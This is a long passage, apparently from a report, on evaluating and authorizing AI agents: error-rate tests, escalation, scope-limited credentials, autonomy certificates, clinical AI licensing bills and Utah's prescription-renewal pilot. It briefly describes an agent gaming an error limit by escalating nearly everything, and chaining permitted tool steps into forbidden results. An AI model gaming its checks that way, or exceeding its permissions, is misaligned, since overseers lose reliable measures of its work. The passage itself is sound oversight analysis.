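Suppose the agent makes 6 errors on 300 requests and competent clerks make 9 on another 300. The agent's observed error rate is 1 percentage point lower, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be up to 1.1 points higher. It therefore fails if the allowed margin is 1 point and passes if it is 1.5. With 600 requests each and the same observed error rates, it would pass with either margin.

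*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses this design to compare nine AI agents with top human performers at working out what unfamiliar software does. An agent counts as non-inferior if the test rules out that it is more than 1 point worse than the humans on a scale of understanding. Each agent faces two challenges, which makes 18 tests, and the study corrects for multiple testing. The condition for claiming that a change to an agent maintains performance is stricter, because the test must rule out a difference of 1 point in either direction.

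The margin is another judgment about acceptable harm. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, bases margins on how much human experts differ from one another. This ties the margin to real practice, but experts may disagree a lot because they often make mistakes, and a wide margin would then allow the software to make them too. Shortfalls can also accumulate. If a retailer compares each new agent with the previous one and allows a 1-point shortfall every time, performance could be 5 points below that of its clerks after five replacements.

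Some evaluations measure how often an agent agrees with people instead of how often it is wrong, as the physician-agreement figures in Utah's prescription case did. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts readings from remotely monitored patients by urgency. Individual reviewers agreed with the agent 62.1% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (59.7%). But because the reviewers disagreed with one another on about 40% of readings, some of their choices must have been wrong.

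The agent's score also depended on how the study combined the reviewers' opinions. The agent caught 88.5% of the readings that needed action according to the majority opinion, but 80% of those that needed action according to the most serious rating from any of three reviewers.

An agent that handled every refund correctly would agree with the average clerk only 93.3% of the time, while one that copied all of the clerk's mistakes would agree 100% of the time. Agreement is therefore a good substitute for correctness only when the people are nearly always right. Otherwise the retailer needs an independent way to establish the right answer, such as carefully rechecking every request on which the agent and the clerk differ, plus a sample of those on which they agree.

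### The careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles, aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety overall. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this standard already applied to human drivers under British law.

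The Department for Transport published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026. Its *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three standards that the government's legal advisers had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and a level safer than the average driver. The draft requires vehicles to match careful and competent drivers. The department regards this as stricter than matching the average, which includes drivers who are drunk or distracted. It rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because requiring one would delay safety benefits.

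The draft lists ten principles instead of a numerical target. Most are about behavior, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The department expects early deployments to be too small to show whether vehicles meet a numerical target, and collision statistics would arrive too late to inform an authorization. The department also doubts that existing records provide a reliable local benchmark. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority describes its careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

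Assessors can test behavior before a vehicle is in use, but the department assumes that vehicles that behave this way will also crash less. Only the annual monitoring that the Act requires could confirm that. The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. It treats this as evidence that the vehicles outperform average drivers, but not necessarily careful ones. The draft requires data on human drivers to come from similar places and represent unimpaired, attentive British drivers who follow the rules. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that American safety results would apply to London's complex roads.

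Another principle is to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A vehicle that saved many drivers' lives but killed more cyclists could violate this principle even if it reduced the average risk.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects to bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots. A pilot system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and officials judge this mainly by reviewing its safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence (Department for Transport, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in early September that no operator had completed even the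 first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British company Wayve had just started a paid service there, with a licensed driver in every car.

Other countries may adopt a similar standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

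### Errors and cases handled

The comparisons so far assume that the agent settles every request, but many agents can *escalate* a case by handing it to a person. Of the refund agent's 6 errors, 5 were among the 20 requests involving suspected fraud. If it escalated all such requests, it would settle the other 280 with 1 error. Its observed error rate would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and its upper bound from 3.9% to 1.7%, which is below the 2.5% limit.

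The retailer would save money too. If staff handle each escalated request for $4 and correct 80% of the errors the agent would have made, handling 1,333 fraud cases a month costs about $5,300, and the remaining errors cost about $13,300 in each group. The total is about $32,000, compared with $80,000 if the agent acts on everything. Staff may take longer on fraud cases than on other requests and get more of them wrong, so the retailer should measure both before relying on these figures.

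An agent can also use escalation to meet an error limit without being useful. One that acts on only the easiest tenth of requests might make no errors, but staff would still have to handle 18,000 requests a month at a cost of $72,000. *READY or Not* (2026), which examines how to qualify agents for use in companies, found that if human reviewers are assumed to be right 80% of the time, 318 of 496 policies for dividing work between agent and reviewer qualify. But 311 of those 318 qualify only because they send every case to a person.

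A pass threshold for an agent that can escalate therefore needs two numbers, such as an error rate below 2.5% on the cases it acts on and at least 80% of cases handled. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets a limit on errors among the answers the AI releases, then chooses the rule that automates the most work within that limit. Experts grade answers that each candidate rule would release, and the method adjusts for the number of rules tested. The refund agent needs a similar precaution because the retailer chose its fraud rule after seeing where the errors fell, which is partly why the rule looks good. The 1.7% bound isn't valid until the agent has passed a fresh test with the rule in place.

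Whether escalating more cases lowers the error rate depends on how well the system's confidence tracks its errors, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out. If the refund agent is most confident when a fraudster has supplied perfect paperwork, a stricter confidence requirement will make it escalate honest customers' untidy requests and decide the fraudulent ones itself.

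## Permissions limited to named tasks and conditions

If the refund agent hands suspected fraud to staff, the retailer can give it authority over the remaining requests alone. Such a permission is a *scope-limited credential*. It states what the agent may do and under which conditions, and it gives no authority for anything else. A complete one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Term | Refund agent's credential |
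|---|---|
| Tasks | Refund requests for clothing and electronics, except suspected fraud |
| Conditions | E-mails in English or Spanish, with the order database working |
| Users | Customers writing for themselves, not resellers or other companies' software |
| Tools | Read the customer's own orders; refund the original payment card |
| Size of action | At most $500 per order and $100,000 a day in total |
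| Supervision | No approval before payment; staff audit 200 decisions a week |
| System version | The model, instructions, tools and refund policy used in the test |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the system changes |

A permission needs separate entries for tools and supervision. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can edit every customer's account may be dangerous even if it often asks for advice, while one that can only use a calculator may do little harm even when it runs unattended. An expiry date is also useful, because customers and products change even when the agent's abilities don't.

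A narrow permission is easier to test on representative tasks. Three hundred e-mails about clothing can represent next month's clothing e-mails much better than they can represent customer service as a whole. But each permission needs its own evidence. Showing that an error rate is below 3% takes 99 error-free tasks, so ten permissions would take 990. More permissions also mean more limits, and a person or system has to recognize during the work when a task falls outside one.

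### Pilots, surgeons, trainees and vehicles

In the United States, a pilot needs a *type rating* to command a jet, or any airplane with a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds. The pilot earns the rating for that type of aircraft by passing a practical test in the aircraft or an approved simulator. The test includes emergencies such as an engine failure. The rating can carry restrictions, such as permission to fly only as second in command. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the type within the past 90 days. It is easy to tell whether a rating covers an aircraft, because everyone knows the aircraft's type before takeoff.

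An American medical license generally covers all of medicine, so each hospital limits what a doctor may do there by granting *clinical privileges* for named procedures. A surgeon may have privileges to remove gallbladders but not to transplant livers. Before granting a privilege, a committee reviews the surgeon's training, references and record of similar operations. Colleagues then observe or review the first cases under the new privilege, and the hospital renews privileges every two or three years. Staff who schedule operations can check each one against the surgeon's list of privileges.

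Very narrow privileges would leave the committee with almost no data on each one. A surgeon who has done a rare operation three times without a complication could still, at 95% confidence, have a complication rate of up to 63%. Hospitals therefore often group related procedures into one "core" privilege, relying on a medical judgment that skill at one procedure carries over to the others. The retailer would have to test whether an agent's skill carries over between tasks in the same way.

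Medical schools and teaching hospitals also have to decide what trainees may do. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing their work into *entrustable professional activities*, units such as admitting a patient or handing a patient over to the next shift. For each activity, a trainee has one of five levels of permission:

1. Watch, but not do it.
2. Do it with a supervisor in the room.
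3. Do it alone, with a supervisor available at short notice.
4. Do it without supervision.
5. Supervise others doing it.

Deployment authority begins at about the third level. A trainee moves up after several supervisors have observed enough cases and discussed with the trainee what would have changed if, say, the patient had been pregnant. The supervisors also judge whether the trainee is honest, conscientious and aware of their own limits. Awareness of limits matters because a trainee working alone usually has to recognize when a case exceeds them and call for help. The permission can lapse if the trainee goes too long without practicing the activity. A retailer could use similar what-if cases to test an agent, but it should run the changed case instead of asking the agent what it would do.

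An automated vehicle has to detect, while moving, whether it is still in the conditions its developer designed it to drive in. These conditions, called its *operational design domain*, include roads, speeds, weather and time of day. In 2023, for example, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Developers test their vehicles under the listed conditions in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. California also required them to certify that their vehicles could not drive themselves outside the domain. A vehicle can use a map to check whether it is on a permitted highway, but it needs sensors and a threshold to determine whether rain is too heavy, and either can be wrong.

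The refund agent's permission has both kinds of border. Ordinary code can check whether an order exceeds $500, but recognizing suspected fraud takes judgment. Suppose the fraud check misses 10% of the 1,333 fraud cases each month. The agent would settle those 133 cases and, at its tested error rate of 25%, get 33 wrong. It would make about 67 errors on all the other requests, so a third of its 100 errors would come from cases it had no permission to settle. The retailer therefore has to test the fraud check as well as the agent.

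### Certificates and delegation policies

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment. The certificates would use the five levels introduced earlier, from the user as operator at level 1 to the user as observer at level 5. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user, and at level 4 it involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action. At level 5 the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

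To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would check that argument with private tests. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate before working with the agent.

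Feng and colleagues also sketch an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise, a user gives it help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, then of level 3, and so on until it passes. With a pass mark of 97%, the refund agent would be at level 4 if it scored 93% alone and 98% when a clerk could reject its decisions. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

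The result depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. A careful clerk might raise the refund agent's score to 98%, while a clerk who approves 200 decisions an hour might leave it at 93%. Feng and colleagues recognize the risk of rubber-stamping. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so a level 4 certificate doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything. A credential has to include who the supervisor is and how much time they have.

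An assisted evaluation also can't show that an agent will always ask for approval when it should. Showing that it skips fewer than one required approval in 1,000 would take 2,995 trials without a lapse. The retailer would do better to have the payment system refuse any large refund that lacks a clerk's approval.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes a more detailed way to write down the limits. Its delegation policy sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the paper's example of a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, the agents may read charts and compare medication lists alone, and they may draft discharge instructions for a clinician. They may never sign a discharge order, change a standing medication order or send the instructions to the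 patient. The policy also specifies when to stop trying, for instance when chart data have been missing for two hours.

Before writing such a policy, a team has to justify using an agent. For the discharge system, that includes committing in advance to a measurable benefit, such as cutting discharge delays by 20% over 90 cases. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on working systems. The scheme's main advantage over a single autonomy level is that one agent can have different permissions for different actions.

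Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether someone who may do something in an online account may also choose an agent to do it. They define a *delegation right* as a revocable authority to let an automated proxy use the account holder's existing privileges. The agent acts under the user's identity and is limited to what the user could do, not to a particular task. A shopper who only wants an agent to compare prices would still have to forbid it to buy.

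Zhang and Xu compare three regimes in an economic model. If platforms can block any agent, users and developers invest too little in agents, since a platform could shut them out later. If users can always delegate to agents, developers invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Under the third regime, *certified delegation*, a platform can refuse agents that fail standards for authorization, security, record-keeping and limits on traffic and data, but it can't refuse an agent that meets them merely for being automated. A credential can therefore restrict a platform's power to exclude an agent as well as restricting the agent. The simulations that favor certified delegation use illustrative numbers, so they show how the argument works but don't estimate the size of the benefits.

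### Licensing clinical AI

In a November 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed licensing medical AI much as states license clinicians. They argue that existing rules for medical software suit narrow tools from a single manufacturer, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A generative system may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's added software, with nobody clearly accountable for the whole.

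Under one proposal, a clinical AI system would take "national board examinations" for defined competencies, followed by a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. Its license would list approved functions, the patients they cover and the degree of autonomy for each. Each hospital would then grant local privileges within that list and could withdraw them if results fell below its thresholds. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke the license. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk uses, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence.

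The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the AMA defines licensure as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Some physicians want firmer limits, and a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March of that year called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

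A much wider permission appears in a model bill for state legislatures, Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Its bill would license companies as a new type of health care provider, delivering care through AI. Version 2.0, from August 2026, decides who needs a license by combining the system's role with the patient's condition:

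| Patient's condition | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | License | License |
| Critical or time-sensitive | License if its advice replaces a clinician's judgment | License | License |

Section 8 grants "universal practice authority" but limits a company's scope to actions that meet three conditions. The Act and the company's class of license must allow the action. The action must fit the model's validated specifications, training data, intended use and performance, as the company submitted them to the state. It must also meet the standard of care expected of a reasonable human provider. A system validated only for skin conditions would therefore have no authority to treat heart failure.

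Permissions under this bill can be broad because a company proposes its own intended use and, once the state has accepted it, regulators would need evidence to narrow it. A company could submit "primary care" as its intended use and validate the system on a mixture of cases in which some conditions barely appear. Section 12 presumes that AI services covered by the act are authorized unless someone identifies a "specific, data-backed safety risk". A general rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do needs substantial evidence of a risk to patients and a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. A hospital, by contrast, asks a surgeon for evidence before granting a privilege.

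New companies would normally spend two years under a provisional license. During that time the state could limit where they operate, how many patients they serve and which conditions they cover, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. With a physician's referral or attestation, a consenting patient could be exempt from the limits on places and patient numbers if, for example, they lived in an area short of health workers or had several chronic conditions. These patients might be sicker than the ones in the original tests. Companies whose results matched or exceeded human benchmarks would get full licenses.

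If the state missed its decision deadline, usually 90 days after a complete application, the company would automatically get a provisional license. The company would only have to swear that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The license would last until the state decided, up to a maximum of 90 days.

The bill's sponsors argue that doctor shortages and long waits already harm patients, and that delay would prolong that harm. They expect people to use medical AI whatever legislatures do, and want it inside a system with insurance, records and legal duties. The Cicero Institute's shorter summary of the bill contrasts this with the consumer apps that patients now use without oversight. The sponsors meant the deadline to keep officials from blocking applications by ignoring them, and the two-thirds rule to keep existing professions from protecting their income.

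These serious arguments about the harm from false failures support fast decisions and a real route to permission, but they don't show that good average results in a broad field justify authority over every condition in it. Nonalgorithmic adds that the bill also protects economic interests, because it caps some damages against companies in the provisional stage. Under Bressman's proposal, a hospital would apply a second, narrower check, but a company treating patients directly through an app would have no hospital to do that.

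Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". The text has also appeared as the *Clinical AI Services Act* on the website of ALEC, a group in which state legislators develop model laws, but as a member's draft, not official policy. At the federal level, ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a proposal to let AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve.

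Draft legislation that Utah published in November 2026 is closer to a scope-limited credential. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), hospitals would have to record the version of every AI tool they run, the patients it serves, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. They would also have to record who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. The draft separates systems that only assist clinicians, systems that act under a written protocol before a clinician's review, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The last two kinds could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that covers Utah's prescription renewals.

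The draft also defines meaningful review. A licensed clinician must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft excludes checking only a sample, checking afterward, confirming only that the software ran, and letting the output proceed unless someone objects. It also excludes review by a clinician who has too many cases, or too little time or information. Without a definition like this, a company could describe almost any arrangement as supervised.

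### Borders that are hard to hold

A task can move outside the agent's permitted scope after it has started. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, which the agent is allowed to settle, but later mentions that the kettle burned a child, so the request is now also an injury claim. Surgeons face the same difficulty when an operation through small incisions has to become an open one, which is a good reason to require skill in both before allowing a surgeon to operate through small incisions.

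The Cicero Institute's bill handles changes of this kind by classifying a patient's condition from the information reasonably available at the time. If apparent heartburn later turns out to be a heart attack, the company hasn't broken the rules merely because the category changed. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help the system notice the change. If the patient mentions pain spreading down one arm, the system has that information and must recognize what it means.

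An agent therefore needs to check throughout a task that it is still within its scope, and more checks mean more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly stops the refund agent on 1% of messages, and a typical conversation has eight. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will needlessly stop 7.7% of conversations, or about 1,500 a month. Testers should include conversations that leave the agent's scope early, late and not at all, and count both how often the agent fails to notice and how often it stops needlessly.

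Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. If the agent may pay up to $500 at a time, a customer can ask for a $1,500 refund in three parts. If it may read customer records and send e-mail, it can send one customer's address to another. Testing each tool separately would not reveal either problem. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, before counting the orders in which an agent could use them.

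Arora and colleagues would prohibit dangerous combinations of tools and require a person or fixed code to check any later step that changes something before it runs. The retailer can often limit the result instead. A $500 cap on each order's total refunds blocks the three-part payment however the agent divides it. Privacy is harder to protect this way, because the system would have to track where information from a customer's record goes. Until it can, the retailer could block the agent from sending free-text e-mail after it opens a record.

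### When an update makes a different system

Type ratings depend on pilots being able to tell when an aircraft has become a different one. The Boeing 737 MAX shared a rating with earlier 737s, and pilots moving to it needed only a short computer-based course, even though it had new flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly after a faulty sensor reading. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Before the aircraft returned to service, US regulators required simulator training for its pilots.

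Software agents change often. Under the proposal by Feng and colleagues, a new model, tool or working environment can invalidate an agent's autonomy certificate. The developer would then reapply, with a faster review for minor changes. The Cicero Institute's bill would require companies to keep a record of every version for two years so that auditors could reconstruct past decisions. However, it exempts components the company can't inspect, such as another firm's large language model, and changes to that model may matter most. Companies would report performance annually, but the bill doesn't require a new test before each update.

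The most thorough response to an update is a full retest on fresh tasks. At the earlier prices of $25 to establish each answer and 25 cents per run, 300 new tasks cost $7,575, or about $91,000 a year with monthly updates. An agent can also fail a retest by chance. If the refund agent's true error rate is still exactly 2% after an update, and the rule allows 6 errors in 300 tasks, the agent would fail a fresh test 39% of the time. A retailer that retested every month would repeatedly withdraw an agent that hadn't become worse, unless it used a longer test.

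A *regression test* reruns old tasks on the new version to see which results change. It costs only $75 because the answers already exist, and chance affects the comparison less because both versions are tested on the same tasks. If an update made no overall difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a new error or a correction. The chance that five changed results would all be new errors would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%, so that outcome would give the retailer good reason to suspect a decline.

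A regression test on old tasks can still miss a serious decline. If an update doubled the error rate to 4% by adding new errors and correcting none, a test on 300 old tasks would reveal five or more new errors only 72% of the time. Developers may also tune new versions to tasks they have seen before. An updated agent might also settle ordinary requests as well as before but stop escalating suspected fraud. Arora and colleagues therefore want regression tests to cover the borders between tiers and the conditions for escalation.

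The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to accept a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the data and tests it will use to check each one, the results it must achieve, and the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

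Such a plan moves the approval earlier but still requires testing. It suits changes the retailer can foresee, such as a new return deadline or product line, each with its own set of test tasks. A new underlying model is much harder to plan for because it can change behavior that nobody thought to list. The retailer could still agree on a procedure beforehand, but it should be a full retest.

A sensible credential would require the retailer to run a regression test after every change, follow a pre-approved plan for routine changes, and test the agent on fresh tasks whenever it gets a new model, a new tool or a wider scope. The vendor would also have to promise not to change the model without notice, and the retailer would need a way to return to the old version if the new one fails. If the vendor withdraws the old model before its replacement has passed, the permission would lapse and staff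 would go back to approving each refund.

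## Granting authority in stages: the Utah prescription agreement

An organization doesn't have to go from approving every action to approving none in a single step. Under *staged authority*, people first review each decision before it takes effect, later review each one afterward, and finally check only a sample. At $4 per review, the refund agent's stages would look like this:

| Stage | Reviews a month | Monthly cost | When staff find a wrong payment |
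|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | 20,000 | $80,000 | Before the money moves |
| Review after action | 20,000 | $80,000 | Soon after the money moves |
| Audit of 10% | 2,000 | $8,000 | Soon after, if it falls in the sample |

Reviewing decisions afterward takes as much work as reviewing them beforehand, but customers get an answer at once and the retailer sees how the agent performs when its decisions take effect. If customers respond to refusals with new stories and the agent pays them, staff will notice within days. This stage makes sense only if staff can correct mistakes, as a retailer often can by recovering a mistaken refund. A doctor can't undo a dose that a patient has already taken.

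### What an audit can detect

At the refund agent's tested error rate of 2%, a monthly audit of 2,000 requests should find about 40 errors. If an update doubled the rate, the audit should find about 80. If the retailer investigated whenever an audit found 55 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 1% of normal months and would miss a doubled error rate about one month in 1,000. Staff might notice the doubling sooner, because after a week they would have found about 18 errors instead of 9.

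Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose that once in 10,000 requests the agent sends one customer's details to another. It does this twice a month, and each case has a one-in-ten chance of being in the audit. The average number of months until the audit finds one is

$$T = \frac{1}{N\,a\,r\,d}$$

where $N$ is the number of requests a month, $a$ the audited share, $r$ the frequency of the error and $d$ the chance that a reviewer recognizes it. If reviewers always recognize the error, the wait averages five months, and the agent will have made it about ten times by then. The audit has a 9% chance of finding nothing in a whole year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the retailer would need 15 months of audits, during which about 30 customers' details would go astray.

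Choosing some cases deliberately can help more than enlarging the sample. Suppose this error can happen only when two customers share an address, as they do in 3% of requests. Staff could audit all 600 of those requests and 1,400 others at random. With the same workload, they would see every such error within the month and still notice if the error rate doubled among the rest. However, the retailer can target only errors it has anticipated.

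### The signed agreement

Utah planned all three stages when it allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to automate prescription renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend the enforcement of rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the heading includes the word "draft", state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. The 12-month term began then, but patients could not use the service until December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

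State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Under the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue.

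The agreement is a limited credential that covers only Utah residents and a list of 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

To renew a prescription, a patient first verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. The system then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If renewal seems appropriate under clinical guidelines, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the system must escalate it to a physician. Patients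 and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Doctronic's authority was to grow in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | Share of requests approved by the AI; agreement with physicians; successful transmission to pharmacies |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
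| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

The agreement calls these measures benchmarks, but its schedule sets no numerical pass mark for any of them. For example, it has no rule for whether the pilot should advance if physicians agree with the AI 85% of the time, or 99%. It also isn't clear whether approving a higher share of requests is better, because a system that checks requests less carefully would approve more of them.

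Published accounts of the agreement differ from the signed text. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires physicians to check them all. If the AI made a certain mistake with 1% of patients, a full review of 1,000 patients would find about ten cases, while a 10% sample would have a 37% chance of finding none.

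The state later changed the rule for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move.

### What 250 patients can show

If physicians found no errors in 250 independent cases, the upper bound on the AI's error rate would be about 1.2%. That bound applies to the average across the list's 192 drugs, which would have only 1.3 cases each on average. Even if patients requested every drug equally often, about 52 drugs would probably not come up. In practice, a few common drugs would account for many of the requests, so more of the list would go untested.

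The revised rule is a clear improvement, but how much it helps depends on how the drugs are grouped. The drug list has nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance. The class for blood thinners and related drugs has only five entries, so each would get about 50 reviews on average. The class for inflammation and pain has 50 entries, including acetaminophen, asthma inhalers and prednisone, so each would get about five. Good results with acetaminophen would help prednisone advance.

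Ordinary requests also include few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of patients ask for a dangerous renewal, that is only five in 250, and an AI that missed 30% of such cases would have a 17% chance of catching all five. Doctronic could learn much more from a few hundred invented patients with known reasons to refuse a renewal, though these cases would be easier to recognize than real patients who don't mention the reason.

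The system can also change while physicians are still counting the first 250 patients. The agreement describes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but it doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count after a change. Those patients could therefore have used several versions of the system.

By phase 3, rare errors would be very hard to detect. If the system renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made a severe mistake once in 10,000 renewals, a mistake would happen about every five months. An audit of 5–10% of renewals would find one only about every four to eight years. A pharmacist or an injured patient would probably notice first. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of to the state, but it might not learn about a patient who goes to a hospital that has no connection with the company.

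The agreement also requires a language model to check every conversation for safety problems. The model could find rare errors far sooner than a small audit if it recognizes them, but the agreement gives no figures for how many errors the model misses.

### The urgent-care study

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study by Hayat and colleagues of 500 online urgent-care visits. Both of the company's founders co-wrote it. According to Doctronic's proposal in the Utah Office of AI Policy agreement, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's better in 36.1% of them. When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time.

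The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, differing in 4 of 500, which is a strong result for urgent care and puts an upper bound of 1.8% on the disagreement rate. But the study didn't test renewals. An urgent-care clinician usually has to work out what is causing a new complaint, and different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, such as rest and fluids. With a renewal, the diagnosis and treatment already exist, and the clinician has to decide whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless. For example, a patient may feel well while their kidneys are failing. To apply the 99.2% figure to renewals, the state would have needed evidence that a system good at urgent care also notices such changes.

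The study was a reasonable basis for starting phase 1, when physicians would check everything, but not for skipping that phase.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

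| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. Based on the same judgments, a program that recommended every renewal without asking questions would have agreed with the physicians on about 74.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. Counting renewals that either physician considered appropriate raises the figure from 91% to 97%. This method could only raise the figure, because renewals that the first physician approved did not get a second opinion. Requiring approval from both physicians would have produced a figure of at most 91%. The second physician usually agreed with the AI, which suggests that many of the first physician's disagreements with it reflected differences between physicians.

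The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so their employer had an interest in the result, though they still objected to one recommendation in eleven. A bigger problem is that they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't ask about it, the physician could approve the renewal without knowing that anything was missing. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues described earlier, people often left out important symptoms when they consulted a language model.

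Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. How much the 97% can show depends heavily on that number. If the AI recommended 100 renewals and 3 remained in dispute, the upper bound on the rate of disputed renewals would be 7.6%. With 1,000 renewals and 30 disputes, the bound would be about 4%.

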